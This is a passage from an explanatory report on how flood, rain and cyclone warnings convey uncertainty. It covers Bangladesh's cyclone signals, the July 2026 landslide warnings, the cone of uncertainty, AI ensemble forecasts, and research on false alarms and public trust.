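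Aitken and colleagues explain that the focus groups aimed to make the probabilities easier to understand, but they don't report how many farmers understood the final text. PxD later surveyed farmers about this, sampling 15,000 in Odisha, 7,275 in Madhya Pradesh and 4,050 in Bihar. In the first Odisha round, it deliberately drew 70% of the sample from farmers who had answered and listened to more calls than average the year before, so a simple average of their answers would make the messages look clearer than they were to farmers in general. PxD's *Monsoon Onset Forecast Dissemination to Farmers in India* lists understanding among the survey topics but gives no results, so the programme's size is not evidence that farmers understood the probabilities.

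A trial in Odisha could show whether adding recorded calls to text forecasts helps farmers. The state government chose 57 blocks at random to receive the calls as well as the ministry's texts, while farmers in about 60 other blocks received only the texts. Harigaya (2025), in *Experimental study of Monsoon Onset Forecast Dissemination (Round 1)*, lists farmers' understanding of probability as one of the outcomes. Both groups received the same kind of forecast, so the trial cannot show whether a probability works better than a plain date. The researchers registered the study in October 2025, two months after the first survey, which gives less protection against picking favourable results than registering it beforehand.

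One recipient's account shows how easily people can mistake a probability for a plain prediction. Parasnath Tiwari, a farmer in Madhya Pradesh, switched to more profitable crops because the message gave him confidence that the season would be long enough. He told PxD that the forecast "was accurate", which is how people judge a yes-or-no forecast. A farmer who thinks of it that way may call the next forecast a failure if the rains start in a week that had a 30% chance.

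### One forecast in six versions

Suppose that on Monday evening a calibrated model gives a 30% chance that the river at Rampur, an invented village, will rise above its danger level within three days. The table shows six ways to communicate this forecast.

| Message | What it keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| "Flood warning. The river at Rampur will pass its danger level." | The place and the event, in very few words | The period, and the 70% chance that nothing happens |
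| "The river at Rampur may pass its danger level by Thursday night." | The place, event and period, and a hint of doubt | The size of the chance, which one reader may take as 5% and another as 60% |
| "30% flood risk." | The number | The place, event and period. A reader may think that 30% of the land will flood |
| "There is a 30% chance that the river at Rampur will pass its danger level by Thursday night." | Everything in the forecast | People who are unsure about percentages. Readers must work out the 70% themselves |
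| "The river at Rampur could pass its danger level at any time before Thursday night. Out of ten forecasts like this one, it passes that level three times and stays below it seven times." | Everything, including the chance of no flood | Brevity. A listener has to remember two numbers |
| Ten drawings of the river gauge, three with water above the red line, and a caption with the place and period | The chance, for people who find numbers difficult | People who can't see the picture, and the place and period for those who can't read the caption |

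At a 3 in 10 chance of flooding, the household beside the embankment should move and the one that has to hire a boat should stay. The first version of the warning pushes both to move, and the second leaves them to guess. With any of the last three, each household can make the right choice if it understands the message. Neither has to calculate a ratio, because each can ask whether it would pay for ten moves to be safe the three times the flood came.

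The fifth version takes about 15 seconds to read aloud, so it suits a recorded call, a loudspeaker or a short radio spot. An office could combine the fourth and fifth versions in a text message: "Rampur: 30% chance (3 in 10) the river passes danger level before Thursday night. 70% chance (7 in 10) it stays below." That is 118 characters in English, but a Hindi version would probably take two texts. A volunteer can carry the picture on a phone or a sheet of card and explain the caption.

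The word that accompanies the number also needs care. "Unlikely (30%)" is fair, but it could persuade the family beside the embankment to stay when it should move. "Could happen (30%)" gives people less encouragement to stay. Stating the 70% chance that it won't happen might also reassure some families too much, a danger covered in a later section.

All six versions describe the river at the gauge, but a family wants to know about its own house. Water may enter a low-lying home before the river reaches the danger level, and a house on a mound may stay dry well after that. A volunteer who knows the village can add a reference point, such as how high the water rose in a flood people remember.

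The sentence about "ten forecasts like this one" is also a statement about the model's record, so an office can honestly use it only if the forecasts have passed a calibration test. Without such a test, the office can still give the model's figure but should describe it as an estimate.

Before the flood season, a district office could test two or three versions of a warning on a few dozen people, including some who can't read. It should ask each person to explain in their own words what might happen, where, by when, and how many times out of ten. Asking only whether the message was clear would encourage people to say yes out of politeness.

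## Signals, colours and advice in cyclone and rain warnings

A warning office can also issue a graded signal, such as a number, flag or colour, and advice on what to do, without publishing the probability. The signal is easy to announce over a loudspeaker, and people don't have to interpret percentages. But each family has to accept the office's judgement of when the risk is high enough to leave home.

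### Bangladesh's numbered signals

Bangladesh numbers its cyclone signals from 1 to 11 and defines them by conditions at its sea ports. The table takes its definitions from The Business Standard's *What are the meaning of marine signals* and the news agency UNB, and its flag code from Bangla Tribune's *Signal codes for storm*.

| Signal | Situation at the port | Red flags |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Squally weather far out at sea, where a storm may form | One |
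| 2 | A storm with winds of 62–88 km/h far out at sea | One |
| 3 | Squalls of 40–50 km/h threaten the port | One |
| 4 | A storm of 51–61 km/h threatens the port, but the danger doesn't yet justify extreme precautions | Two |
| 5, 6, 7 | A storm of 62–88 km/h will bring severe weather to the port | Two |
| 8, 9, 10 | A storm of 89 km/h or more will bring severe weather to the port | Three |
| 11 | The port has lost contact with the Storm Warning Centre, and local officers expect a devastating cyclone | Three |

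The signal numbers combine wind speed, distance and direction, though they look like a scale of danger. Signal 2 means stronger winds than signal 4, but further away. Signals 8, 9 and 10 all mean the same wind speed. For the port of Chattogram, the number is 8 if forecasters expect the storm to cross the coast to the south, 9 if to the north, and 10 if over or near the port. A ship's captain can use this information because the wind direction depends on which side the storm passes. A family on the coast will naturally think that 10 is worse than 8, yet a village south of the port could take a direct hit under signal 8. When Cyclone Remal approached in May 2024, forecasters gave the ports of Payra and Mongla signal 10 and those of Chattogram and Cox's Bazar signal 9, as risingbd's *Great danger signal 10 at Payra, Mongla ports* (2024) reported.

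The system handles uncertainty through timing rather than probabilities. Forecasters raise the signal number as the storm gets closer and they become surer of its path. People are asked to do little at low signals and to leave home only at the highest ones. The two-stage triggers for anticipatory cash follow the same logic.

A signal starts as a bulletin from the Storm Warning Centre, part of the Bangladesh Meteorological Department. The centre sends it to the prime minister's office, radio and television, the disaster ministry's control room and the Cyclone Preparedness Programme, according to the Asian Disaster Reduction Center. The programme, which the government and the Red Crescent run together, has about 76,020 volunteers, half of them women, in 3,801 units of 20 (Bangladesh Red Crescent Society's *Cyclone Preparedness Programme (CPP)*). The volunteers pass on the signal, help people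 to shelters, and give first aid after the storm.

Plans differ on how much time this leaves. Slides by Parvin, a researcher at Kyoto University, give the lead time as 36 hours for signals 1 to 3, 24 hours for signal 4, 18 hours for signals 5 to 7, and 10 hours for signals 8 to 10. In a simulation exercise described by the Anticipation Hub, evacuation starts at signals 8 to 10, 36 to 24 hours before landfall. Under that plan, people also move livestock to shelters and harvest crops and fish. A household could do most of this in a day and a half, but very little of it in ten hours, some of which would probably be at night.

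Volunteers also have to persuade people to take the flags seriously. Mohammed Manirul Islam, a government official, told UNDRR, the United Nations office for disaster risk reduction, that their role is "to fight complacency". UNDRR credits them with much of the fall in cyclone deaths, from 138,000 in 1991 to 10,000 or more in 2007, though we can't tell from these totals how many lives the signals saved, because Bangladesh has also built thousands of shelters and no two storms are alike. Better evidence of the volunteers' importance is that other parts of the warning system now copy them. Trainers from the programme have taught Rohingya refugees from Myanmar in the Cox's Bazar camps to use the same flags and sirens, according to UNHCR's *As cyclones loom, Bangladesh leads push to protect Rohingya refugees*. UNDRR reports that Bangladesh also plans to send alerts to every phone in a chosen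 area, even when networks are congested.

### Colours that combine chance and damage

The India Meteorological Department uses four colours. Green means no action, yellow means keep up with the news, orange means be prepared, and red means take action. The forecaster picks the colour from a grid with the likelihood of the weather on one side and its likely impact on the other. A simplified, invented grid shows how this works.

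| | Minor damage | Moderate damage | Severe damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low chance | Green | Green | Yellow |
| Medium chance | Green | Yellow | Orange |
| High chance | Yellow | Orange | Red |

The colour carries more information than a warning level on a river gauge because it combines the likelihood of a flood with the harm it could cause. An unlikely but deadly flood can therefore get a warning when an equally unlikely but harmless one doesn't. But people can't work out the likelihood or the harm from the colour alone.

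The invented household beside the embankment owns animals and grain worth 8,000 taka and can move everything for 1,000 taka. A yellow warning could mean either a 20% chance of a deep flood that would destroy all of it, or an 80% chance of a shallow flood that would ruin only the 2,000 taka of grain on the floor. In both cases, the household would lose an average of 1,600 taka by doing nothing, so moving everything would save it an average of 600 taka.

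For 100 taka, though, it could lift the grain onto a platform. In the shallow flood this saves 1,600 taka on average, so it is a much better choice. In the deep flood the water covers the platform and the 100 taka is wasted. The household that needs a boat should also lift its grain before a shallow flood and do nothing before a deep one. Both households need to know which flood is coming, but the colour doesn't show this.

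Colour scales also need testing, because people have their own ideas of what a colour such as orange means. *Communication and dissemination of probabilistic flood warnings* (Lumbroso and von Christierson, 2009), a review for England's Environment Agency, describes the choice of colours as critical to how people interpret a forecast map and recommends user surveys to find suitable ones. It also reports that surveyed users preferred a map or graphic with an explanation beside it.

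### Adding the damage and the advice

An impact-based warning describes how strong the weather will be, what effects it will have and what people should do. For example, "very heavy rain" becomes "water may enter ground-floor homes near the canal tonight, so move food and bedding upstairs". On 6 July 2026 the India Meteorological Department put Mumbai under a red alert and urged residents to avoid non-essential travel, which is more useful to a commuter than a rainfall figure in millimetres.

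The argument for such warnings is that most people can't work out the consequences of a forecast. A farmer may know what 100 millimetres of rain does to her field, but probably not what it does to the hillside she moved to last year. The office has flood maps, records of past disasters and engineers to consult. It can also work out the consequences once for everybody, so that thousands of families don't each have to do it in a hurry.

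Warnings work best when the advice fits a place and people can carry it out. Montu (2026) reports in *How to Protect Coastal Communities From Tide-Related Loss and Damage in Bangladesh* that a high-tide warning reached a village in Satkhira, on the country's south-western coast, in July 2026. Residents rushed to a weak spot in the embankment and repaired it before the water came through. A warning for a small area can make this kind of response possible, though one case doesn't show how often it happens.

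In *The Influence of Impact-Based Severe Weather Warnings on Risk Perceptions and Intended Protective Actions*, Potter and colleagues (2018) showed New Zealanders different warnings of an imaginary storm. Those whose warnings described the storm's impacts understood the threat better and worried more, but they were no more likely to say they would act. People may behave differently in a real storm, so this finding doesn't settle whether describing impacts leads people to act.

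Critics object that an impact-based warning hides the probability and takes the decision away from people. Under the cost-loss rule, families with different costs of leaving should leave at different probabilities, so one order can't suit them all.

The objection is strong for grain and animals. It is weaker where lives are at stake and there is little time, because almost any family that knew the danger would leave despite what they might lose. Even then, an office that orders people to leave takes on some responsibility for limiting their losses, for example by providing a shelter with room for cattle. An order can also convey uncertainty. "Leave the hillside tonight. Slides like last year's are possible, though most slopes will hold" is still an instruction, and it prepares people for the likely outcome that their own house survives.

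### The Bangladesh rains of July 2026

In July 2026, rain fell for days on the hills of south-eastern Bangladesh. Floods and landslides, a risk forecasters had identified in advance, had killed 51 people by 12 July, according to the official count in *Flood, landslides claim 51 lives so far* (2026) from the state news agency BSS. The Star's *Rohingya deaths in Bangladesh landslides call for a reckoning with systemic failures* (2026) reported on 11 July that landslides alone had killed at least 30 people in four days.

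The journalist Pinaki Roy (2026) blames the language of the forecast in *Bangladesh's warning system struggles to keep pace as climate events intensify*. The Bangladesh Meteorological Department has kept the same five rainfall classes since independence, and the top one, "very heavy", covers everything above 88 millimetres a day. Roy argues that a resident who prepares for 89 millimetres may be entirely unprepared for 200. The official warnings combined two classes as "heavy to very heavy", meaning any amount from 44 millimetres up.

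India divides heavy rain into more classes. By Roy's figures, "heavy" starts at about 66 millimetres, "very heavy" at 115 and "extremely heavy" at 205. The table applies both countries' classes to Roy's two examples and to the rain that four gauges recorded in the 24 hours before the department's landslide warning of 8 July.

| Rain in 24 hours | Bangladesh's class | India's class |
|---|---|---|
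| 89 mm (example) | Very heavy | Heavy |
| 103 mm (Cox's Bazar) | Very heavy | Heavy |
| 165 mm (Rangamati) | Very heavy | Very heavy |
| 200 mm (example) | Very heavy | Very heavy |
| 210 mm (Bandarban) | Very heavy | Extremely heavy |
| 277 mm (Ambagan, Chattogram) | Very heavy | Extremely heavy |

Under India's scale, Chattogram and Bandarban would have stood out, but Cox's Bazar, where 28 of the 51 deaths happened, would have been in the mildest of the three heavy classes. The Cox's Bazar reading comes from one gauge on one day, and landslides depend on how much water the soil has absorbed over several days and on how steep and bare the slope is. Better daily rainfall classes would have done little for Cox's Bazar. The Daily Star's *Warning system struggles to keep pace as climate events intensify* (2026) reports that the department is considering new classes, which would help most with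 city flooding.

The warnings differed much more in where they applied and what they advised.

| Warning | Rain forecast | Places at risk of landslides | Advice on landslides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 July, heavy rain | 44–88 mm to over 88 mm a day | "Hilly areas" of Chattogram Division | Remain alert |
| 8 July, landslide | 200–500 mm in total over three days | Named sub-districts and four city wards, plus the whole of two districts | Evacuate immediately to shelters |
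| 21 July, landslide | 44–88 mm to over 88 mm a day | Hilly parts of the whole division | Evacuate immediately |

The Bangladesh Meteorological Department issued its *Heavy Rainfall Warning* (2026) at 8:27 a.m. on Sunday 5 July. It covered six of the country's eight divisions. That night landslides killed nine people in Cox's Bazar, eight of them Rohingya refugees, according to BSS's *9 killed in overnight landslides in Cox's Bazar* (2026). A family that followed the official advice to "remain alert" would have been at home and probably asleep.

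The Bangladesh Meteorological Department's *Landslide Warning* (2026) is a much better message. It lists the places, gives a rainfall total, tells people to go to shelters, and suggests what to carry and whom to help first. The department dated it from 3 p.m. on 8 July, but the stamped time of issue is 5:20 the next morning. Either way, it came more than two days after the first deaths. Earlier on 8 July, the department's *Heavy Rainfall Warning* (2026) for all divisions mentioned only that landslides might occur in hilly regions.

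Forecasters already had the information to name places sooner. In August 2025 RIMES (2025), a regional early-warning organisation that works with the department, produced a bulletin that graded landslide risk by sub-district. It gave its highest grade to Naikhongchhari in Bandarban and to Teknaf and Ukhiya, the two sub-districts that contain the Rohingya camps. Forecasters could have attached the same list to the warning of 5 July.

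Officials did respond to the forecast, which complicates Roy's claim that it failed to trigger an adequate emergency response. After 5 July, the disaster ministry opened its national coordination centre around the clock and districts convened their disaster committees, according to *Bangladesh* (2026) by the Inter-Cluster Coordination Group, which coordinates aid agencies. From the morning of 6 July, officials with loudspeakers urged people to leave nine dangerous hills in Chattogram city and opened shelters nearby (BSS's *Chattogram residents urged to evacuate nine hazardous hills immediately* (2026)). The response was fast by ordinary standards, but it began the morning after the first fatal landslides. A clear instruction on 5 July might have started it half a day earlier.

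The Chattogram official in charge explained the evacuation by citing the port's signal 3, which he took to mean a higher risk of landslides. Signal 3 means squalls of 40–50 km/h at the port. Wind and rain often arrive together in the monsoon, so the signal was a reasonable hint, but days of soaking rain with little wind would not have triggered it. He used a signal meant for ships because there was no equally familiar one for hillsides.

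The warnings have one field for uncertainty, called "certainty". It comes from the Common Alerting Protocol, an international format for emergency messages, in which "likely" means a chance of more than about 50% and "observed" means that the event has already happened or is under way. The department marked the warning of 5 July as "likely", but that one label covered both rain across most of the country and landslides on particular slopes, which have very different chances. On 21 July it issued two warnings two minutes apart about the same expected rain. It marked the *Landslide Warning* as "likely" and the *Heavy Rainfall Warning* as "observed", although the rain was due the next day. A phone alert that relied on this field would have reported that the rain had already started.

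A numerical probability would not have helped much either, unless it was very local. ABC News' *Bangladesh relocates refugees after landslide kills at least 5 children* (2026) reports that by 9 July landslides had killed at least 13 people in camps that house more than a million. That is about one person in 77,000, and few people would leave home for a risk that small. The risk on a steep, bare slope was far higher, but nobody can estimate it without knowing the slope. For landslides, naming the hillsides at risk is more useful than giving an average probability for a district.

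Even when a warning names the place, people face practical obstacles to acting on it. The Inter-Cluster Coordination Group reports that the charity Save the Children reached more than 705,600 people with voice messages and early warnings, supported the evacuation of over 1,300 households with about 415 volunteers, and gave 6,000 taka each to 400 households at risk. The group also lists difficult terrain, inaccessible shelters, language barriers and poor mobile access as limits on warning and evacuation, especially for Indigenous women and girls, older people and people with disabilities. Reaching someone's phone is therefore weak evidence that they could understand the message and leave. Officials in Cox's Bazar reported that refugees were often reluctant to leave despite warnings, and the next section discusses the reasons.

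By 9 July the authorities in Cox's Bazar had 640 cyclone shelters ready and were encouraging people on high-risk hills to move, according to the Needs Assessment Working Group's *Flash Update #1* (2026). But the aid agencies had only a draft plan for acting ahead of landslides, and their flash flood plan covered only the north-east. Bangladesh has a practised routine for cyclones, with flags, volunteers and shelters, but it had nothing as well rehearsed for rain on hillsides.

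The warning of 21 July shows the opposite problem. The department told residents of hilly and sloping land across the whole division to evacuate immediately, but the only reason it gave was the usual "heavy to very heavy" rain. Very few people on those slopes would have been in real danger. In late September, bdnews24.com's *Five districts face very heavy rain as landslides loom* (2026) carried another forecast with the same label, which had already covered both ordinary monsoon days and the disaster. An evacuation order works as a signal only if the department reserves it for places and days of unusual risk.

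### The cone on a cyclone map

Cyclone forecasters also have to show people where a storm may go. On 17 November 2026, Skymet, a private Indian weather company, forecast that a new cyclone in the Bay of Bengal would probably make landfall between Kakinada and Bapatla in Andhra Pradesh. Sharma (2026), in *Cyclonic Storm Over Bay of Bengal*, added that "significant track uncertainty remains" and expected the storm to become very severe. After weakening, the storm, Cyclone Akvan, came ashore three days later near Gopalpur in Odisha, roughly 375 kilometres up the coast from Kakinada. When a storm approaches a coast at a shallow angle, a small change in its direction can move its landfall a long way.

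Many weather agencies draw this uncertainty as a cone that starts at the storm's current position and widens along the forecast track. In the best-known version, from the US National Hurricane Center, forecasters draw a circle around the expected position of the storm's centre at set times, such as 12, 24 and 72 hours ahead. They choose each radius so that the centre would have fallen inside the circle in two-thirds of their forecasts over the previous five years. The cone is the area that the circles sweep out.

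The storm's centre therefore falls outside the circle about one time in three. The cone also does not show the storm's size, wind, rain or flooding. It widens because forecasts are less accurate further ahead, even though the storm itself may be shrinking. Because the circles are based on past forecast errors, the cone is just as wide for a storm on an easily predicted path as for one that could turn either way.

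Suppose the cone reaches 150 kilometres on each side of the forecast track and the storm's damaging winds extend 200 kilometres from its centre. A village 250 kilometres from the track is outside the cone. But if the centre moves along the cone's edge on that side, the damaging winds will reach 350 kilometres from the forecast track and hit the village.

Broad and colleagues (2007) documented the confusion in *Misinterpretations of the "Cone of Uncertainty" in Florida during the 2004 Hurricane Season*. Many people looked mainly at the line down the middle of the cone. Hurricane Charley's forecast line ran towards Tampa, but the storm turned and struck well to the south, surprising many residents there even though they were inside the cone. Other people thought the danger stopped at the cone's edge.

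Experiments have since isolated the effect of how a forecast map is drawn. In *Effects of ensemble and summary displays on interpretations of geospatial uncertainty data*, Padilla, Ruginski and Creem-Regehr (2017) showed university students hurricane maps and asked how much damage an oil rig at a marked point would suffer. Students who saw a cone were more likely to believe that the storm would grow as it moved. Those who saw a bundle of separate possible tracks made this mistake less often, but they thought a rig was in more danger if one of the lines happened to run through it, although the lines were only a sample of the possible paths.

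Explaining the cone helps only partly. Boone and colleagues (2018), in *Explicit versus actionable knowledge*, found that people who had read an explanation made fewer mistakes about the cone's meaning, but did not always use what they had learned when judging damage. The participants in these experiments were American, many of them students. The India Meteorological Department also draws a cone on its cyclone maps, and would learn more from a test with fishing families in Odisha or Andhra Pradesh than from another at an American university.

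Forecasters can answer a household's question more directly with other maps. Lumbroso and von Christierson describe American maps that show the chance of hurricane-force winds at each place, including one for Hurricane Katrina in 2005, and others that show the chance of the storm passing within 75 miles. A reader needs to find only one place and one number. But forecasters still need to issue a separate warning for rain and flooding.

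### Many possible tracks from AI models

AI models can produce many possible cyclone tracks with much less computing than conventional models. In June 2025 Google opened Weather Lab, a website showing cyclone forecasts from an experimental AI model, which produces 50 scenarios up to 15 days ahead. Google reported that in tests on 2023 and 2024 storms in the Atlantic and eastern Pacific, the model's five-day forecasts placed storms an average of 140 kilometres closer to their actual positions than the leading conventional ensemble, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. The European centre put its own AI ensemble into regular service in July 2025. The US weather agency followed in December with AI models that improved its track forecasts but were less accurate on storm strength.

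As with the monsoon forecasts, the share of runs gives a raw probability that needs a calibration test before anyone relies on it. If 10 of 50 tracks pass within 100 kilometres of a town, that probability is 20%.

Forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center have used Google's runs as one source among several. In October 2025, as Hurricane Melissa moved towards Jamaica, one forecaster noted that it reached category 5, the highest strength, in roughly 40 of the 50 runs. He described this as a possibility but was not yet ready to forecast it because the track was uncertain. Melissa struck Jamaica at category 5, though one storm can't show that 40 runs out of 50 means an 80% chance. The evidence reached the public through the forecaster, who weighed the runs and issued one official strength and one track, with a few sentences of doubt in a technical note.

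The public map loses the same information because the width of its cone comes from past errors. The cone doesn't narrow when all 50 runs agree or widen when they split into two groups. Weather Lab publicly shows the separate tracks, with a notice that its forecasts are experimental and that people should rely on their official agency for warnings. Visitors therefore see the uncertainty without advice, and may read meaning into individual lines, as the students in the oil-rig experiment did. An agency could avoid both problems by using the runs to calculate a chance for each district and printing it beside the evacuation advice.

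### Cyclones around the Bay of Bengal

Akvan was the third cyclone to threaten India's east coast within a month, according to Reuters' *India begins evacuations ahead of third cyclone within a month* (2026). On 16 November, four days before landfall, Odisha ordered its southern districts to start evacuating vulnerable areas, while the storm was still a deep depression and its track was uncertain (Daily Pioneer's *Odisha orders early evacuation in vulnerable areas amid looming cyclone threat* (2026)). The order came a day before Skymet forecast that Andhra Pradesh was more likely to be hit. A state that acted only on the most likely landfall would have had far less time to evacuate.

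Odisha evacuated more than 300,000 people for Cyclone Akvan, according to Outlook India's *Cyclone Akvan Weakens After Landfall Near Gopalpur; IMD Forecasts Further Weakening* (2026), and escaped major damage. Senapati (2026), in *Cyclone Akvan makes landfall, Odisha escapes major damage*, credits the evacuations and constant monitoring. The storm weakened before landfall, which must also have helped, and nobody can tell from one cyclone how many of the 300,000 would have been harmed had they stayed home. Some of them may well remember the warning as a false alarm.

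The two earlier storms hit Andhra Pradesh. Cyclone Murasu struck on 3 November (bdnews24.com's *Cyclone Murasu makes landfall in Andhra Pradesh, uprooting trees and power poles* (2026)). Cyclone Arnab came ashore in late October, after officials had moved tens of thousands of people (Euronews' *India evacuates tens of thousands as Cyclone Arnab makes landfall* (2026)). The New Indian Express' *Cyclone Arnab kills three, over 87,000 evacuated in Odisha, Andhra Pradesh* (2026) reports that about 57,000 people went to relief camps in Andhra Pradesh, more than 30,000 moved in Odisha, and three died. Arnab weakened after landfall, but the India Meteorological Department still put six districts under a red alert for rain. Because the colour shows expected damage, it can stay red as the wind drops, unlike a wind signal.

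Cyclone Ditwah, in November 2025, had modest winds for a cyclone, but its rain set off floods and landslides that killed more than 600 people in Sri Lanka, many of them in the central hills. Sri Lanka's landslide agency already used three warning colours, with red meaning evacuate. But many families in those hills are Tamil-speaking tea workers, and critics complained that official warnings came out in Sinhala and English while the Tamil versions were late or missing. People can understand a colour code without translation, but they need the name of the hillside and the way to the shelter in a language they know.

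## How false alarms and missed events affect trust

A warning office that warns early, or at low probabilities, will produce many false alarms. Forecasters have long worried that people who move their animals for nothing will stay at home the next time. A fall in response to later warnings because of earlier false alarms is called the cry-wolf effect, after Aesop's fable of the shepherd boy whose false cries of "wolf" lead the villagers to ignore him when a real wolf comes.

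The main argument for warning less often assumes that people notice false alarms, that false alarms lower their trust in the warnings, that people with less trust are less likely to act, and that this harm is greater than the good the extra warnings do. If any of these assumptions is false, an office that raises its warning threshold to protect its credibility will leave some families unwarned without enough benefit to justify it.

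### What people count as a false alarm

Much of the evidence comes from tornado warnings in the United States. The National Weather Service counts a warning as a false alarm if no tornado touches down in the warned area while the warning is in force. By that definition, about three in four tornado warnings are false alarms.

The public uses the term "false alarm" more loosely. In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) interviewed 804 people by telephone in 17 counties, within about a month of a tornado or tornado warning there, and asked them to describe a false alarm.

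| What people meant by a false alarm | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Forecasters had good reason to warn, but the event didn't happen as predicted | 41.1% |
| The warning had no good reason behind it | 35.2% |
| Didn't know | 8.5% |
| A siren test, or a fault in the system | 6.8% |
| Nothing happened (no further explanation) | 6.1% |
| There is no such thing as a false alarm | 2.3% |

People in the second group blamed mistaken storm spotters or said that forecasters had lied to them. The same false alarm can therefore greatly reduce one listener's trust in a forecast office and leave another's unchanged, depending on whether they think the office had a good reason to warn.

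People also underestimate how often false alarms happen. On a scale from 1 ("never") to 10, 65% of those interviewed rated the frequency in their area as 1 or 2, although the official false alarm ratio was above 50% in most of the areas. After the researchers controlled for other differences between people, a county's official ratio did not predict its residents' ratings, but people who trusted local weather forecasters more perceived fewer false alarms.

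Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found an even wider gap between perceived and actual false alarm ratios in online surveys of 4,162 residents of the south-eastern United States. On average, respondents thought 39% of tornado warnings were false alarms, while the official figure for their counties was about 87%. The two figures were almost uncorrelated (about 0.01). Roughly 30% of respondents lived in counties where every tornado warning in the previous five years had been a false alarm.

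One likely reason is that nobody tells the public when a warning turns out to be false. Someone who hears a siren and then a violent thunderstorm may well conclude that the warning was right.

Floods are probably harder to misjudge, because a family knows whether water came into the house and will remember carrying sacks of grain up an embankment. The family may also count more false alarms than the official record does. In the invented village from the first section, 12 of 30 warnings were hits. If each of those 12 floods reached a third of the houses, a typical house flooded after four of the 30 warnings. The office would report a false alarm ratio of 60%, but a family in that house would have experienced a ratio of 87%.

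Large warning areas, such as the squares of Google's flash-flood model, widen this gap because a warning counts as a hit even if only the next village floods. The effect of near misses on trust is less predictable. If the river stops just below the doorstep, one family may be glad it prepared, while another may decide that the warning office exaggerates.

### The road-salting experiment

Experiments can show whether false alarms lower trust, because researchers control how many each person receives. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) asked people to play the manager of a road-maintenance company. LeClerc (2014) gives a fuller account in his University of Washington doctoral dissertation, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*.

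The analysis included 354 of the 388 students who took part. On each of 60 imaginary winter nights, they saw a temperature forecast and decided whether to salt the roads. Salting cost $1,000 in play money, and leaving the roads unsalted on a freezing night cost $5,000, so salting was worthwhile whenever the chance of frost was above 20%. Most participants also received advice from a computer, which recommended salting when the chance of frost reached 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%, depending on the group. It froze on 18 of the 60 nights.

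| Computer advised salting at | Nights it advised salting | False alarms | False alarm ratio | Freezing nights without a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 | 68% | 0 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 | 64% | 2 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 | 60% | 6 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 | 53% | 11 |

Participants trusted the advice more when it gave fewer false alarms, but the difference was small. On a six-point scale, average trust rose from 2.3 in the 10% groups to 2.8 in the 40% groups. People followed the advice more closely at 20% and 30% than at 10% or 40%. The 40% groups trusted the advice as much as any other group did, but their decisions matched it no more often than those of people who received no advice. They had good reason not to follow it, because the computer advised against salting on nights with a 35% chance of frost.

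Raising the advice threshold from 20% to 30% made no statistically significant difference to trust, compliance or the quality of decisions. Keeping it at 20% and adding the chance of frost to the message improved both compliance and decisions. The average expected cost of a night's decision fell from $1,050 to $991, which closed nearly half the gap to the $920 that perfect decisions would have cost. Trust rose from 2.4 to 2.8, though that increase could be due to chance.

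The same line of research also found that giving people the probability can make them less likely to act. In an earlier version of the game, salting was worthwhile above a 17% chance of frost. When the chance was between 17% and 23%, participants who saw it salted less often than those who saw only the temperature, probably because it looked too low to bother with. A family beside the embankment, for whom moving is worthwhile above a 12.5% chance of flooding, could make the same mistake at 20%.

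The experiment shows that false alarms can lower trust even when nothing else differs, though the effect was modest across the false alarm ratios tested. Those ratios never fell below 53%, so the results don't show how people respond to a system that is usually right. The participants also had an average age of 19, made 60 decisions in one sitting and risked almost nothing.

### What people did when the warnings were real

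The American surveys disagree about whether false alarms make people less likely to act. Trainor and colleagues asked people what they had done about the recent warning or storm, and compared the answers with the county's official false alarm ratio. Their estimates imply that for each ten-percentage-point increase in the ratio, the odds of taking any protective action fell by about 18%, and the odds of taking shelter, compared with doing nothing, by about 39%. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, found that tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 killed and injured more people in areas with higher false alarm ratios, after controlling for other differences.

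Lim and colleagues found that neither a county's official false alarm ratio nor the number of warnings it had received predicted whether people had acted. People who believed that false alarms were common were slightly more likely to have taken action. This could be because people who sheltered unnecessarily are more likely to remember the false alarm than people who ignored the siren.

They also asked how people feel after a false alarm. Relief and gratitude rose sharply and fear fell, while anger hardly changed. About 58% said they would be more likely to listen to the next warning and follow its directions. But 44% said they would be more critical of it, and 55% said they would look for more information before deciding. Checking further is sensible when a river will take three days to rise, but it could be fatal in a flash flood.

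Both surveys have weaknesses. Trainor and colleagues compared only 17 counties, 11% of the people they tried to reach took part, and almost a third of those who did were over 65. They urge caution about their result. Counties with many false alarms may also differ in other ways, such as having weaker storms that give people less reason to shelter. Oddly, a county's false alarm ratio predicted what people did but not how common they thought false alarms were, although the cry-wolf effect is supposed to work through people's beliefs. Lim and colleagues relied on paid volunteers' memories of past tornadoes and guesses about their own future behaviour. Almost everyone in their sample also lived with a very high ratio, which makes its effect hard to detect. The surveys leave open whether false alarms reduce action moderately or hardly at all.

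People also have reasons to stay that have nothing to do with past warnings. When Lim and colleagues gave people who had not acted a list of possible reasons, respondents chose "I did not believe the storm was a threat" 1,341 times, a previous experience that suggested they were safe 868 times, and disbelief in the alert's accuracy only 459 times. LeClerc's dissertation cites one analysis of American hurricanes in which most people who had evacuated unnecessarily would leave again, and another in which residents preferred to judge their own situation rather than follow a general order.

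Some Rohingya refugees stayed on their hillsides in July 2026 because of obstacles that would have existed even if every earlier warning had been right. An office that blames low evacuation on the cry-wolf effect could issue fewer warnings, even though people needed a path, a shelter or a translation.

Evacuation counts from the Bay of Bengal don't settle whether there is a cry-wolf effect either. Odisha moved about ten times as many people for Cyclone Akvan as it had some three weeks earlier for Cyclone Arnab, which came ashore in another state. The earlier evacuation clearly didn't prevent a large one for Akvan, but the counts don't include how many people were told to leave and stayed. Testing for the effect would mean comparing the share of people who stayed behind after the next order in villages that had evacuated for Arnab and in similar villages that hadn't.

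### Indian farmers who stopped answering

Surendra and colleagues' study of coffee growers in Karnataka is the closest evidence to the flood programmes, because it followed thousands of rural Indians as they received real forecasts, some right and some wrong. Between April and August 2024, the recorded-call forecast service described earlier enrolled 27,120 farmers in stages and logged whether they answered the calls.

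The researchers studied false alarms that occurred naturally. They counted one whenever a forecast gave at least a 50% chance of rain and satellites then recorded none. They accounted for the season and recent rain, which affect how much a farmer wants a forecast. The analysis covers about 343,000 calls.

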